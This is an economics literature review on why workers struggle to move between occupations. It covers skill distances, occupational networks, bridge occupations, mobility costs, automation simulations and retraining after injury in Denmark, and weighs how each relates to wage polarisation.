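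In *Moving Up* (2021), Escobari, Seyal and Daboín Contreras of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, combined a government survey with résumés to track moves between 428 occupations. They called an occupation low-wage if its median pay was below $17.26 an hour. Over ten years, 43 per cent of workers in these occupations left low-wage work. The chance of leaving halved about every four years, and by the tenth year it was 1 per cent.

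The chance of leaving low-paid work may fall over time because the work makes people harder to employ elsewhere, or because the people best able to leave go first. Suppose half of all low-wage workers have a 15 per cent chance of leaving each year and the other half have none. Over a decade, 40 per cent of the workers leave, and the average chance among those who remain falls from 7.5 per cent in the first year to under 3 per cent in the tenth, although no individual's chance has changed.

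Escobari and her co-authors used an algorithm to group occupations that often exchange workers, and found 15 clusters. Moves within a cluster were 3.8 times as likely as moves between clusters. Five clusters, with 37.5 million workers, had below-average pay and prospects, and they call these "sandpits". The sandpits are cleaning; transport and production; assembly and machine operation; food and customer service; and personal appearance. Only 38 per cent of these workers' moves raised their pay by more than the average for people starting at the same wage.

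The first three sandpits involve mostly physical work, as the skill-barrier argument predicts. The other two depend heavily on dealing with people, and one of them, customer service, is in the socio-cognitive cluster of the 2018 skill map. Workers whose skills are not mainly physical can therefore have poor prospects too.

"Steppingstones" are jobs that pay less than $30 an hour but often lead to jobs that pay more. They made up 16.5 per cent of employment in 2019, and official projections implied that their share would shrink. "Skyways" are jobs outside the sandpits that sandpit workers can realistically enter and that offer room to advance, such as some in construction and IT support. Skyways resemble the bridge occupations that *The Network Origin of Slow Labor Reallocation* (Bocquet, 2022) studies using French data.

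An assembler who loses a job to a machine would normally look for work in a similar occupation, but automation can shrink those occupations too, because they tend to be exposed to similar machines. Official projections showed 21 of the 26 occupations in the cluster of assemblers and machine operators shrinking.

### How well skills predict where people go

Frank and colleagues measured how similar two occupations, j and j′, are with

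similarity(j, j′) = Σ_s min(onet(j, s), onet(j′, s)) / Σ_s max(onet(j, s), onet(j′, s))

The numerator uses the lower of the two jobs' ratings for each skill, and the denominator uses the higher. Two jobs with identical ratings score 1. In the invented ratings used earlier, waiters and electricians score 1.4 / 2.6 = 0.54, while waiters and sales engineers score 1.0 / 3.0 = 0.33.

The team then tried to predict how many people moved between each pair of occupations, using 36,536 job changes from the Current Population Survey between 2012 and 2018. The broad types of skill in the table are cognitive, physical, routine and nonroutine.

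| Information used to predict moves | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| Number of people employed in the two occupations | 15.5% |
| Employment and similarity in broad types of skill | 18.3% |
| Employment and similarity in detailed skills | 21.9% |
| All of these, and how they interact | 23.7% |

Detailed skills predict job changes better than broad skill types do, and the broad measure has almost no effect once the regression includes the detailed one. For example, surgeons and air traffic controllers have the same cognitive share, but their similarity in detailed skills is only 0.54, and hardly anyone could move directly from one job to the other. The main obstacle to a move may therefore be the particular skills a job needs, which the division between physical and cognitive work indicates only roughly.

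More than three quarters of the variation remains unexplained. The regression also uses the logarithm of the number of moves. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the regression apparently leaves out pairs of occupations that nobody moved between, which are the pairs where a barrier would be highest.

### Embeddedness and pay

Frank and colleagues also wanted to know whether a worker's position in the local job market affects pay. They defined the embeddedness of occupation j in city c as

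e(c, j) = Σ_j′ similarity(j, j′) × share(c, j′)

where share(c, j′) is the fraction of the city's workers who are in occupation j′. Embeddedness is high when many local workers do jobs that need similar skills. The table gives it for three occupations in two imaginary cities. In the first, 60 per cent of workers are waiters, 30 per cent are electricians and 10 per cent are sales engineers. In the second, the shares of waiters and sales engineers are swapped.

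| | City of waiters | City of sales engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Waiter | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Electrician | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sales engineer | 0.43 | 0.76 |

The same job can therefore be highly embedded in one city and unusual in another.

The team used three collections of résumés, with 1.2 million, 3.2 million and 8 million job changes. In the first two, moves that lowered a worker's embeddedness tended to lead to better-paid work, even after the team adjusted for the cities involved and the share of graduates in each occupation. In the third, less embedded jobs had higher estimated salaries. Workers also tended to become less embedded as their careers went on.

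The negative link between embeddedness and pay seems to conflict with the idea that central positions are best. A highly embedded worker has many similar jobs nearby, and economists usually expect good alternatives to raise pay, because workers can threaten to leave. *Employer Concentration and Outside Options* (Schubert, Stansbury and Taska, 2022) uses 16 million résumés to study how such alternatives affect wages. But high embeddedness also means that many other people nearby could do the worker's job, and the negative link suggests that this competition lowers pay more than the alternatives raise it.

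The two ideas may be compatible. Frank and colleagues also calculated each occupation's PageRank, a centrality score that is high when an occupation is similar to many others that are themselves similar to many. Without embeddedness in the regression, a rise in PageRank was associated with lower pay in one résumé collection and higher pay in another. With embeddedness included, it was associated with higher pay in both. Workers may do best with skills that many kinds of job use but few local people have. However, adding embeddedness changed the estimates so much that their exact sizes are unreliable.

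A waiter can most easily move to jobs that need similar skills, and many of those jobs will be equally embedded and badly paid. This fits the skill-barrier argument, but the results don't show that becoming less embedded causes higher pay. Also, the main wage measure is the average for an occupation in a city, so it doesn't capture any difference between a worker's own pay and that average.

Education is also a much stronger predictor than embeddedness. A regression with the change in the occupation's share of graduates, along with cities, years and the type of move, accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in pay changes in one collection and 49 per cent in the other. Adding embeddedness to a regression that also includes PageRank raises the share of variation accounted for by only three to five percentage points.

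### Whether moving has become harder

*The Network Structure of Occupations* (Lin and Hung, 2022) compared American job changes in 1983–92, 1993–2002 and 2008–17, using data on 1.9 million people and 252 occupations. Lin and Hung linked two occupations by their rate of exchange, which is the number of people who moved between them in either direction divided by the number who worked in the two occupations the year before. If 25 people moved between two occupations with a combined 218 workers, the rate would be 0.11.

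Their preferred algorithm grouped occupations into 9 communities in the first period, 13 in the second and 17 in the third. For example, blue-collar work split into construction, mechanics, factory work and the operation of heavy machines, and restaurant and bar jobs separated from other personal services. Four other algorithms gave different numbers, but all produced more communities in the last period than in the first. The share of moves that stayed within a community rose from 53 to 65 per cent.

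*Flows and Boundaries* similarly reports that the boundaries between groups of occupations became more rigid from 1989 to 2015. By contrast, Villarreal (2020) found that American men were changing occupation more often than two decades earlier, and moving to a wider range of occupations. Both findings can be true if people change occupation more often but mostly stay within the same group of occupations.

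Lin and Hung also found that people moved less between occupations with different physical demands throughout the period studied. Differences in quantitative, creative and social tasks became more strongly linked to fewer moves, while the link weakened for analytical tasks. This evidence partly supports the idea of a rising skill barrier and, unlike the studies of job requirements discussed earlier, covers the 1990s. However, people also moved less between occupations that differed in their mix of men and women or of racial groups, even when the work was similar.

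The most direct link between job changes and wages is what Lin and Hung call contagion. If two occupations exchange many workers, employers in each have to compete with pay in the other. Lin and Hung estimated that an occupation's pay is about 2 to 4 per cent higher when pay in the occupations linked to it is 10 per cent higher. They then recalculated wages as if the network had stayed as connected as it was in 1983–92. Wage variance between occupations still rose, but by about 10 per cent less.

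That estimate depends on a strong assumption. Linked occupations can affect each other's pay, so Lin and Hung predicted pay in the linked occupations from their other features, such as their share of graduates. This works only if those features don't affect the first occupation's pay in some other way.

Even if the estimate is right, the effect accounts for a small part of the rise in inequality. Hunt and Nunn attribute only 14 per cent of the growth in American wage inequality to differences between occupations, and a tenth of that is less than 2 per cent of the total growth. Lin and Hung cite earlier research that gives those differences a much larger role. Their measure is also of spread, which can rise without wage polarisation.

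The cause of the fragmentation is uncertain too. Jobs may have become more specialised, but Lin and Hung also suggest that firms now train and promote fewer of their own staff. A weak job market can't be the whole explanation, since the network also fragmented during the 1990s boom.

### Where men leaving routine jobs went

The routine-biased account often assumes that displaced workers end up in low-paid service jobs. Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, tested this by following American men from 1976 to 2007. An earlier version of the paper, *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2012), gives detailed figures. Cortes sorted jobs into three groups: professional and managerial work, service work, and routine work, which included factory, transport, clerical and sales jobs.

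To compare workers of different ability, Cortes estimated

log(wage) = θ(group, year) + γ(worker, group) + controls + error

Here θ is the pay common to everyone in a group of jobs in a given year, and γ is how much more or less a man persistently earns than others in that group. Cortes used γ to divide routine workers into fifths. "Ability" in this study therefore means lasting earning power, which could come from skill, schooling or a good employer.

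The most able routine workers were the most likely to move into professional and managerial jobs, and the least able were the most likely to move into service jobs. But in every ability quintile, more of those who left routine work moved into professional and managerial jobs than into service jobs. Before 1991, 10.4 per cent of routine workers moved into professional and managerial jobs over a two-year period, and 1.9 per cent moved into service jobs. Afterwards, the figures were 13.4 and 3.0 per cent.

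There are two reasons to be cautious about the large number of upward moves. First, Cortes points out that even random moves would mostly be upward, because far more men work in professional and managerial jobs than in service jobs. Second, a foreman who becomes a manager counts as leaving routine work, although the new job may need many of the same skills. Still, the figures show that many routine workers were not confined to routine and service jobs.

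The next table compares the pay growth of men who left routine work with that of men who stayed. The ranges come from different ways of measuring pay.

| Move out of routine work | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| To professional or managerial work | 6–12% more | 14–16% more |
| To service work | About 14% less | 5–12% more |

Workers who moved down from routine to service jobs lost pay at first but did better in the long run than those who stayed. A later review, *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (Cortes, 2019), makes the same comparison and reaches the same conclusion. One reason is that routine work was losing value. For a man of constant ability, the pay for being in a routine job fell by 17 per cent relative to service work from 1976 to the mid-2000s, while the pay for being in a professional or managerial job rose by 25 per cent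 relative to service work.

These changes fit the routine-biased account well. They are a form of wage polarisation, and Cortes found them in the pay attached to jobs while holding workers' measured ability constant. A skill barrier could have made the changes larger by limiting how many men left routine jobs, but a barrier that stayed the same wouldn't have produced them.

Men who stopped working don't appear in comparisons of old and new jobs. In *Disappearing routine jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2017) found that routine employment shrank mainly because people in a few demographic groups became less likely to hold routine jobs. The same groups accounted for much of the rise in low-paid manual employment and in the number of people without jobs. Some of these people may never have held a routine job, so the decline may partly reflect a change in the jobs people started in, or in whether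 they worked at all.

### Skills without a degree

A worker may have the skills for a better job and still not get it. Blair, Castagnino and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for STARs*, argue that this is common among Americans without bachelor's degrees. ("STARs" stands for workers "skilled through alternative routes", such as experience at work.) They measured the distance between two occupations by comparing the importance of 35 O*NET skills, each rated from 1 to 5:

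distance(i, j) = √ Σ_s (onet(i, s) − onet(j, s))²

A better-paid occupation counted as within reach if the skill distance was below 2.5, at least a tenth of its workers had no degree, and the survey recorded at least one person making the move in four years. A distance of 2.5 equals a difference of about 0.4 points on every skill, and 70 per cent of actual job changes covered a shorter distance.

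Of 68 million workers with a high-school education but no bachelor's degree, 30 million had skills close to those of an occupation in a higher pay band. Moving to such an occupation would raise their pay by an average of $11 an hour. Another 33 million could move to a better-paid job within their current pay band, and 5 million already earned more than twice the median for their state.

Blair and colleagues suggest that employers treat a degree as a signal of skill because they can't easily judge what someone has learned in an unrelated job. Workers may also not know which other jobs would use their skills. Degree requirements could have a large effect because 74 per cent of new American jobs between 2007 and 2016 were in occupations that typically required a degree, while only 38 per cent of the workforce had one.

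The 30 million figure is probably too high as an estimate of workers who could start a better job immediately. The 35 skills leave out subject knowledge, so two jobs can look close even if one requires years of study. The distance between two jobs is also the same in both directions, so it doesn't show whether a worker has more or less skill than a job needs. One of the suggested moves is from statistical assistant to financial analyst, an occupation in which 89 per cent of workers have degrees.

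Some of the pay estimates are also doubtful. In one example, childcare workers in New York earn $10.29 an hour and could earn $38.13 as bartenders, a surprisingly high wage that may be based on very few survey responses. The average gain of $11 an hour would shrink if millions of workers made these moves.

Even by this generous measure, only 1.4 million of the 34 million workers in the lowest pay band had skills close to those of a top-band job, while 18.8 million had skills close to those of a middle-band job. Removing degree requirements might therefore help many low-paid workers move into middle-band jobs but leave most of them far from top-band ones. Blair and colleagues call the exercise descriptive and don't claim to have shown what holds workers back.

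A follow-up, *Skills, Degrees and Labor Market Inequality* (Blair, Debroy and Heck, 2021), comes closer to testing the cause. It measured how sharply the rate of moves between two occupations falls as the skill distance between them grows. Workers with and without degrees faced similar obstacles when moving between jobs with similar skill requirements. But distance was a greater obstacle for workers without degrees when they moved to better-paid jobs that needed more skill.

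We would expect that pattern if employers trusted graduates to learn on the job but did not give others the same chance. We would also expect it if graduates had skills that their current jobs didn't use, which a measure based on those jobs would miss.

The gap did not shrink when employers were short of workers. The follow-up treats this as evidence that differences in skill aren't the whole explanation. But if employers used degrees only as a convenient filter, they should be most willing to drop the requirement when they can't fill vacancies. The persistent gap could mean either that employers are slow to change their hiring habits or that applicants without degrees lack the skills needed.

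### False moves and missing people

Survey staff turn people's descriptions of their work into occupation codes, and a small error rate can create many false moves. Suppose 30 of 1,000 cleaners actually change occupation in a year, and coders give the wrong occupation to 2 per cent of those who stay. That adds about 19 false moves, so nearly 40 per cent of the recorded moves never happened. If coders mostly confuse similar jobs, the data will exaggerate how often people move between jobs with similar skills. Confusing very different jobs, even occasionally, will make the barriers between them look lower than they are.

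Coding errors matter especially for the 2020 estimate by Blair and colleagues, who counted a path as plausible if even one move along it was recorded. They may also affect Cortes's figures. Of the men who moved from routine to professional or managerial work, 38 per cent had changed group again two years later, mostly back to routine work. Some probably did return, but others may have been miscoded and never left routine work. As a check, Cortes looked at years before 1981, when coders made fewer errors because they read several years of a person's answers together. Abler men were still more likely to move up, and less able men to move down.

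Lin and Hung used a part of the Current Population Survey that reduces the problem. Interviewers ask whether the person's main job last year was the same as the present one. If it was, the old job automatically gets the same code, so only people who report a change can appear to have moved. About 9 per cent of people had changed occupation in the first and last periods, and about 10 per cent in 1993–2002.

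Résumés follow people for longer but cover fewer kinds of people. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that their collections probably don't represent the American workforce, and that they contain more people in high-earning occupations. A cook who finds work through a friend may never write a résumé, and one who does may leave out short jobs. Collecting more résumés will not fix this. The ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, has built a similar map from more than 100 million observations in CVs, but it also omits workers without a CV.

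The Brookings figures also leave out job moves with a period of unemployment in between, so they miss many of the displaced workers who matter most to both explanations.

### What would separate the causes

Some comparisons suggest that job skills are not the only obstacle. *Moving Up* reports that white licensed practical nurses, who provide basic nursing care, are more likely to become registered nurses, while Black and Hispanic ones are more likely to move down into home health and personal care. O*NET lists the same skills for all of them. Discrimination could explain the difference, but so could the cost of further training, family duties or the distance to a nursing school.

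To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow workers who start in the same job, test their skills directly, and record their qualifications, where they live, which jobs they apply for and how employers respond. Each cause would then leave a different pattern in the data.

| Obstacle | Pattern in the record |
|---|---|
| Skills | Among applicants with the same qualifications, those with higher test scores get the better jobs |
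| Degree requirements | Applicants with equal scores do worse without a degree, and the gap closes when employers drop the requirement |
| Discrimination | Applicants with equal scores and qualifications do worse if they belong to a particular group |
| Location | Workers with equal scores do better where there are more vacancies nearby |
| Lack of information | Workers rarely apply until someone tells them about suitable jobs |
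| Preference | Workers know about the jobs but don't apply, or they turn down offers |

The tests would have to cover skills that the starting job doesn't use, since existing records miss those. Workers would also have to take them repeatedly. If a cleaner's scores rose before a move to office work, the cleaner had learned something first. If they rose only afterwards, the new job taught the skills, and the main obstacle had been getting hired.

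## Models that estimate the cost of changing occupation

Without repeated tests of workers' skills, economists have to infer what keeps people from changing occupation by looking at the moves they do make and the pay they give up. Economists can't tell from counts of job changes whether people stay because they lack the ability to do another job or because they prefer their own, so they use models to estimate how high the cost of moving must be, given how few people move to jobs that seem better.

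### Putting a price on a move

In the simplest version, a worker in occupation k moves to occupation j when

V(j) − V(k) > c(k, j)

V is the pay the worker expects over the rest of a career, and c is the cost of moving. The cost has two parts:

c(k, j) = a × distance(k, j) + b(j)

The first part of the cost of changing occupation grows with the difference between the tasks in the two jobs. The second part is a fixed cost of entering occupation j, such as the price of a licence.

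Suppose a warehouse worker would earn $20,000 more over a lifetime as a lorry driver. Learning the unfamiliar tasks would cost the equivalent of $5,000, and the licence and lost pay would cost $25,000, so the worker stays in the warehouse. A free course in the unfamiliar tasks wouldn't change this decision, but halving the other costs would.

Economists can't observe the cost of changing occupation directly. They choose costs that make workers in the model move as often as real workers do, so anything the model leaves out can end up in the estimate. In *The Performance of Recent Methods for Estimating Skill Prices in Panel Data*, Böhm and von Gaudecker (2021) say the cost probably varies with people's families, where they live and whether one employer offers both jobs. They consider it impossible to observe enough of these factors, so they treat the cost as unknown. They also show that ignoring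 it can make people who change occupation seem to learn faster than they do. If workers move only for a large rise in pay, part of that rise compensates them for the cost of moving, not for new skill.

### How much of the cost comes from unfamiliar tasks

*The Costs of Occupational Mobility* (Cortes and Gallipoli, 2018) estimates that differences in tasks account for no more than 15 per cent of the cost of moving between most pairs of American occupations. Most of the rest is a cost of entering the new occupation, which is the same whichever occupation the worker leaves.

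Cortes and Gallipoli's 2014 draft describes the model in detail. Every worker receives an offer from every occupation and takes the one with the highest payoff, which includes anything the worker values as well as pay. The cost of moving, d, divides the payoff, so a cost of 2 halves it and a cost of 1 means that moving is free. The model then predicts

movers from k to j / stayers in k = [A(j) / A(k)] × d(k, j)^(−θ)

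A is how attractive each occupation is on average, and θ is higher when workers differ less in how well each job suits them. Cortes and Gallipoli set θ at 3.23, using the spread of pay among young workers. If two occupations are equally attractive, about 11 workers move for every 100 who stay when the cost is 2, and about 3 move when the cost is 3.

They used the Current Population Survey from 1994 to 2012 to measure month-to-month moves between 37 broad occupations, and 14 ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles to measure how the occupations' tasks differ. The table shows how much each kind of difference adds to the cost of moving.

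| Difference between the old and new jobs | Addition to the cost |
|---|---|
| Task distance greater by one standard deviation | 19% |
| New job in a different task group: routine cognitive | 14% |
| New job in a different task group: nonroutine cognitive | 20% |
| New job in a different task group: nonroutine manual | 30% |
| New job in a different task group: routine manual | 58% |

The largest addition is for routine manual work, although the skill-barrier argument might suggest it would be for nonroutine cognitive work, which includes most professional jobs. Professional jobs are hard to enter mainly because of their entry costs, which tend to be highest in the most attractive occupations. For example, entry costs are high for health professions, which are attractive, and low for clerical jobs, which are not.

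Even a move between similar jobs seems costly. Removing the difference in tasks would raise the payoff for a teacher who became a manager by only 2 per cent, while removing every cost of the move would almost triple it.

Removing task costs would still raise the share of workers who change occupation each month by 7.4 percentage points in the median occupation, which is large compared with actual rates of 1 to 10 per cent. But this is only about 13 per cent of the increase that would occur if every occupation also became as easy to enter as the easiest one.

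The data show directly that people move less between occupations with different tasks. When the task distance between two occupations is one standard deviation greater, there are about 43 per cent fewer movers per stayer. (The draft says 57 per cent, but that is the change in the logarithm.) The estimated total cost of moving depends much more on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that everyone has an offer from every occupation, so a worker who stays because there are no vacancies elsewhere appears to face a high cost of moving.

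Some skills are counted under entry costs rather than task costs. Everyone outside nursing lacks clinical training, for example, so the time needed to get it counts mostly as an entry cost. The 15 per cent figure therefore means that the barrier depends mostly on the job a worker wants to enter, and much less on how far its tasks are from those of the worker's present job. Skills as a whole may make up more than 15 per cent of the barrier. The result weakens the idea that workers are held back by their position in a skill network more than it weakens the broader claim that they lack skills.

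The distance measure may also miss differences in the level of jobs' ratings. It compares the pattern of two jobs' ratings, each measured relative to the average job, so the distance is zero between a job slightly above average on every rating and one far above average in the same proportions. Moving up also costs the same as moving down, apart from differences in entry costs.

Cortes and Gallipoli found that tasks accounted for a fairly stable share of the cost of changing occupation from 1994 to 2013. This gives little support to the idea that skill barriers rose, although total costs could have risen while the share stayed the same. The draft also uses task ratings published in 1991, which can't show jobs growing less alike. In *Digitalization, Change in Skill Distance Between Occupations and Occupational Mobility*, Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli (2026) argue that technology changes the skill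 distances between occupations as well as the demand for workers, and use online job postings to study the digitalisation of the 2010s.

The model explains how workers choose between occupations whose attractiveness is already given. It can't produce wage polarisation because it has no equation for how pay changes when workers move.

### How fast workers gain and lose skills

Skill maps show that two jobs need different skills, but not how long it takes to learn them. Lise and Postel-Vinay (2020) estimated how long workers take to learn cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills in *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation*. They combined O*NET's job ratings with a survey that has followed a group of young Americans since 1979, and estimated these people's initial skills from measurements taken before they started work.

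In the model, workers improve the skills they use and gradually lose those they don't. Heckman (2021), in lecture slides about a 2018 draft, describes the rule as a steady movement towards what the job requires:

change in skill per year = γ × (level the job requires − worker's level)

The speed γ can differ between kinds of skill, and between learning and forgetting. In this invented example, a worker with a skill level of 0.20 takes a job that requires 0.60.

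| Speed of learning | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (γ = 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Slow (γ = 0.05) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| None (γ = 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Lise and Postel-Vinay report in their 2017 draft that manual skills adjust quickly and bring moderate returns, while cognitive skills adjust much more slowly but bring much higher returns. Interpersonal skills also bring moderate returns and hardly change over a career.

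Slow learning of cognitive skills would supply the mechanism that the skill maps lack. A machine operator who moves to another factory can soon pick up the new manual skills, but one who moves to an office may be underqualified for years. Employers also lose a lot by hiring someone whose cognitive skills are too weak for the work, so they have little reason to let people learn on the job. A cleaner who was good at mathematics at school gradually loses that skill because cleaning doesn't use it.

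The size of the employer's loss is uncertain. The 2017 draft put the loss from an underqualified worker several orders of magnitude above that from an overqualified one. Leith (2020), summarising the published article in *Assessing multidimensional worker skill levels and their allocation*, describes it as more than twice as high. Both versions imply that employers lose more from too little cognitive skill than from too much, but such a large change suggests that the estimate is sensitive to the model's setup.

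Another result fits the skill-barrier argument less well. According to Heckman's slides, most job offers in the model require modest cognitive and interpersonal skills, and people entering the labour market have, on average, much more of both than these jobs need. If that is right, many people start in undemanding jobs because better offers are scarce, and their skills then decline to fit the job. A survey of experienced workers in these jobs would show that they lacked cognitive skills, partly because of the work they had been doing.

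The estimates also separate interpersonal skills from cognitive ones, which the 2018 map grouped in one cluster. Calling both "socio-cognitive" hides a difference that matters when workers change occupation. If interpersonal skills hardly change, a shy machine operator may never become a good negotiator, but a waiter may already have the interpersonal skills for a better job and lack only the cognitive ones.

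The survey records people's early abilities and their later jobs and pay, but the model has to infer how their skills changed in between. It also assumes that people learn specialised skills only from the jobs they hold. Leith notes that most workers get their cognitive skills through education, before or after they start work. The slow speed of learning therefore applies to learning on the job, and a good course might be quicker.

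Lise and Postel-Vinay cite an earlier model by Yamaguchi in which motor skills account for about half of the wage growth of people who left high school without a diploma. In the same model, cognitive skills account for all of the wage growth of high-school and college graduates.

Lise and Postel-Vinay's model holds the mix of job offers and firms' technology fixed, so it can explain a lasting gap between careers but not wage polarisation, which is a trend and would require something else to change. They cite evidence from Lindenlaub that in the 1990s cognitive skills became more valuable in jobs that required them, while manual skills became less valuable in jobs that required those. If workers learn cognitive skills slowly, such a change could raise pay at the top for many years before enough of them caught up. It doesn't explain why pay at the bottom would rise relative to the middle.

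### Bridge occupations in France

Bocquet's 2024 study uses a French database in which experts at the national employment agency list which moves between occupations they consider feasible immediately and which they consider feasible after training. A move may be feasible in only one direction. For example, a doctor may be able to become a nurse even if a nurse can't become a doctor.

The resulting network has about 500 occupations, and each links to only seven others on average. The occupations form clusters, with manufacturing jobs in one part of the network and jobs in fields such as banking and insurance in another. A few bridge occupations, including logistics technicians, secretaries and business consultants, connect the clusters. Bocquet identifies bridges as occupations that lie on many of the shortest routes through the network and whose neighbours have few links to one another.

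Unemployed workers who changed occupation were about 95 per cent less likely to enter an occupation with no link to their old one than to enter one the experts considered immediately accessible. This is a useful check on the experts' list, because they relied as little as possible on past moves when they drew it up. However, the agency created the database to help match job seekers with vacancies, so some people may have made these moves because an adviser suggested them.

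Bocquet then followed about 196,000 men aged 25 to 55 in the private sector from 2013 to 2019. Wages grew by about 8 percentage points more for men who passed through a bridge occupation than for others of similar age who had started in the same occupation. Average wage growth was only 3.5 per cent. The men who used bridges also ended up in occupations where unemployment was about 0.8 percentage points lower.

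This is the most direct evidence so far that the route between jobs matters, but Bocquet describes it as a correlation. Ambitious workers may be more likely both to take a bridge job and to get a pay rise. The main comparison group also includes men who never changed occupation, so some of the gain may come from changing occupation by any route. Bocquet repeated the analysis with a comparison group of men who had moved at least twice, which partly addresses this.

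Secretarial work is also a standard example of routine work, so the two explanations could interact. If software reduces the number of secretarial jobs, secretaries lose work and factory workers lose a possible route into office jobs. Automation could then raise the skill barrier even if workers' skills stay the same.

### What happens when automation hits a network

Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, had already simulated how restricted movement between occupations affects unemployment. They linked 464 American occupations according to how often people moved between them from 2010 to 2017. In each step of the simulation, some workers lose their jobs, and each unemployed worker applies for one vacancy. Workers are more likely to apply to an occupation if it has many vacancies and if people from their old occupation have often moved into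 it.

The team compared this network with an imaginary one in which every worker can enter every occupation equally easily. They then simulated automation, using earlier estimates of which occupations computers could take over.

| | Unemployment before automation | Peak during automation |
|---|---|---|
| Observed network | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Free movement | 4.1% | 4.7% |

Long-term unemployment could change very differently in occupations that were equally easy to automate, such as dispatchers and pharmacy aides. It rose by 21 per cent among dispatchers and fell by about 17 per cent among pharmacy aides, who could move more easily into growing occupations. Long-term unemployment also rose among childcare workers and electricians, whose jobs were hard to automate, because workers displaced from other occupations competed with them for vacancies.

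Low-paid occupations were more likely to suffer from the restrictions, as the skill-barrier argument predicts. But this result depended on which jobs the team assumed would be automated. When the team instead used estimates based on which jobs suit machine learning, the effect of the network had no significant relationship with pay.

The links come from data, but the team's interpretation of them is an assumption. Past moves depend on more than skills, so skills alone don't explain the gap between the two networks. The simulation also assumes that people keep following the same routes after automation changes where the jobs are. It holds constant the total number of jobs that employers want to fill, so the extra unemployment comes only from moving workers between occupations.

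Bocquet's model explains more of the adjustment process. The simplest version has three occupations in a line, with a bridge in the middle. Workers look for jobs only when unemployed, and only in their own occupation or one next to it. If demand falls at one end and rises at the other, the time needed to adjust is approximately

T = (1 + h_end / h_bridge) / s

Here s is the share of workers who lose their jobs each quarter, and h is the rate at which job seekers find work in each type of occupation. If demand falls in the bridge and rises at both ends, the time is only 1 / s. With s at 2.5 per cent, which Bocquet treats as typical, the formulas give these results.

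| Where demand falls | Job-finding rate in the bridge | Adjustment time |
|---|---|---|
| In the bridge | Same as at the ends | 40 quarters |
| At one end | Same as at the ends | 80 quarters |
| At one end | Half the rate at the ends | 120 quarters |

These times measure the average pace of adjustment. If the remaining gap shrank at a constant proportional rate, about 63 per cent of the adjustment would be complete by the stated time.

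A congested bridge occupation can therefore delay everyone who has to pass through it. But adjustment takes ten years even when displaced workers can move directly into every growing occupation, because workers in this version of the model have to lose a job before they change occupation. Much of the delay comes from that assumption rather than from a lack of skills.

Bocquet's full model uses the French network and lets people look for other jobs while employed. In a simulation of robots replacing work that involves moving objects, adjustment takes about 39 quarters. Some occupations near the centre of the network, such as retail assistants and security guards, take more than 80 quarters because workers keep passing through them. The delay cancels about 40 per cent of the economic gain from robots. Bocquet considers 39 quarters a minimum, partly because the model assumes that workers new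 to an occupation are immediately as productive as experienced ones.

The model also suggests that governments should subsidise jobs in bridge occupations. A 5 per cent subsidy there shortens adjustment by about three times as much as a subsidy in growing occupations, but only by 2.3 per cent, or less than three months out of nearly ten years.

None of this shows that slow adjustment causes wage polarisation. The simulation by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues includes crowding but not wages. Bocquet models wages, but sets the changes in productivity to match earlier estimates of how robots affect pay in each occupation. Wages in that model also don't depend on how many workers are in an occupation, so displaced workers can crowd into service jobs without pushing down pay there. The model therefore excludes the main way that a skill barrier was supposed to make low pay worse.

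## Training trials and labour market shocks

Researchers who use models have to infer why people stay in their jobs. Better evidence comes from events that change one worker's circumstances but not a similar worker's, such as an accident, a lottery for a training place or the decline of an occupation. These events help show whether low-paid workers can't move to better jobs or could move but don't.

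### Danish workers who could no longer do physical work

A back injury can end a carpenter's career without affecting the ability to read, calculate or negotiate. In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023) followed 14,481 Danish workers who had lost earning capacity in accidents at work. The typical worker was a 43-year-old man with a vocational qualification and a physically demanding job. Earnings fell by about 40 per cent on average and stayed down.

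Most of these workers did not retrain. Even among those whose schooling gave them direct entry to higher education, only about 13 per cent had started a degree or other formal qualification within ten years. Those who did mostly chose bachelor's programmes of about four years, and hardly anyone took short courses. They usually studied subjects close to their old trade, such as construction engineering for a construction worker. In the American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025), Humlum said that no craft workers had taken up programming courses. According to the same article, about 30 per cent of injured workers in their 20s and 30s went back to school, but only 7 per cent of those in their 40s and almost nobody over 50 did.

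People who retrain probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two would be misleading. Humlum and his co-authors instead compared injured craft workers whose vocational qualifications gave them direct access to a bachelor's degree with similar injured workers whose qualifications didn't. Danes choose a trade at about 16, and only some vocational qualifications give this access. A carpenter can enter a degree in construction architecture, while a landscape gardener must first complete three years of high school. The researchers weighted the data so that the groups matched in age, pay, years of schooling, occupation and injury.

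Several checks suggest that the comparison is fair. The two groups had similar school grades at 16, and comparable workers who had no accident later earned about the same whether or not they had access. Workers over 55, who rarely retrain even when they can, also did about equally well after an accident in both groups.

Ten years after the accident, workers with access were about 10 percentage points more likely to have started a degree. Their average earnings were also higher, by about 10 per cent of what they had earned before the accident. If access helped only by letting people study, then

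gain per retrained worker = difference in average earnings / difference in share retrained = 10% / 10% = 100% of earlier earnings

The gain is so large because, without a degree, the people who retrained because they had access would have ended up entirely on disability benefits. After they got the degree, about 80 per cent had jobs, and they earned 25 per cent more than before the accident.

The physical demands of their jobs also fell from 1.7 standard deviations above the average to 0.3 below it, while the cognitive demands rose from average to 0.7 above. This is strong evidence that some people in physical jobs can move into cognitive work in mid-career.

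The 25 per cent rise overstates the gain from retraining because it compares pay ten years apart. Humlum and colleagues estimate that the retrained workers earned only about 3 per cent more in their jobs than they would have without the accident. Their lifetime income was about 1 per cent lower because they had spent years in education. They also calculate that retraining the same people without an accident would have raised their lifetime income by less than 1 per cent. A healthy carpenter may therefore be able to do cognitive work but have little financial reason to switch.

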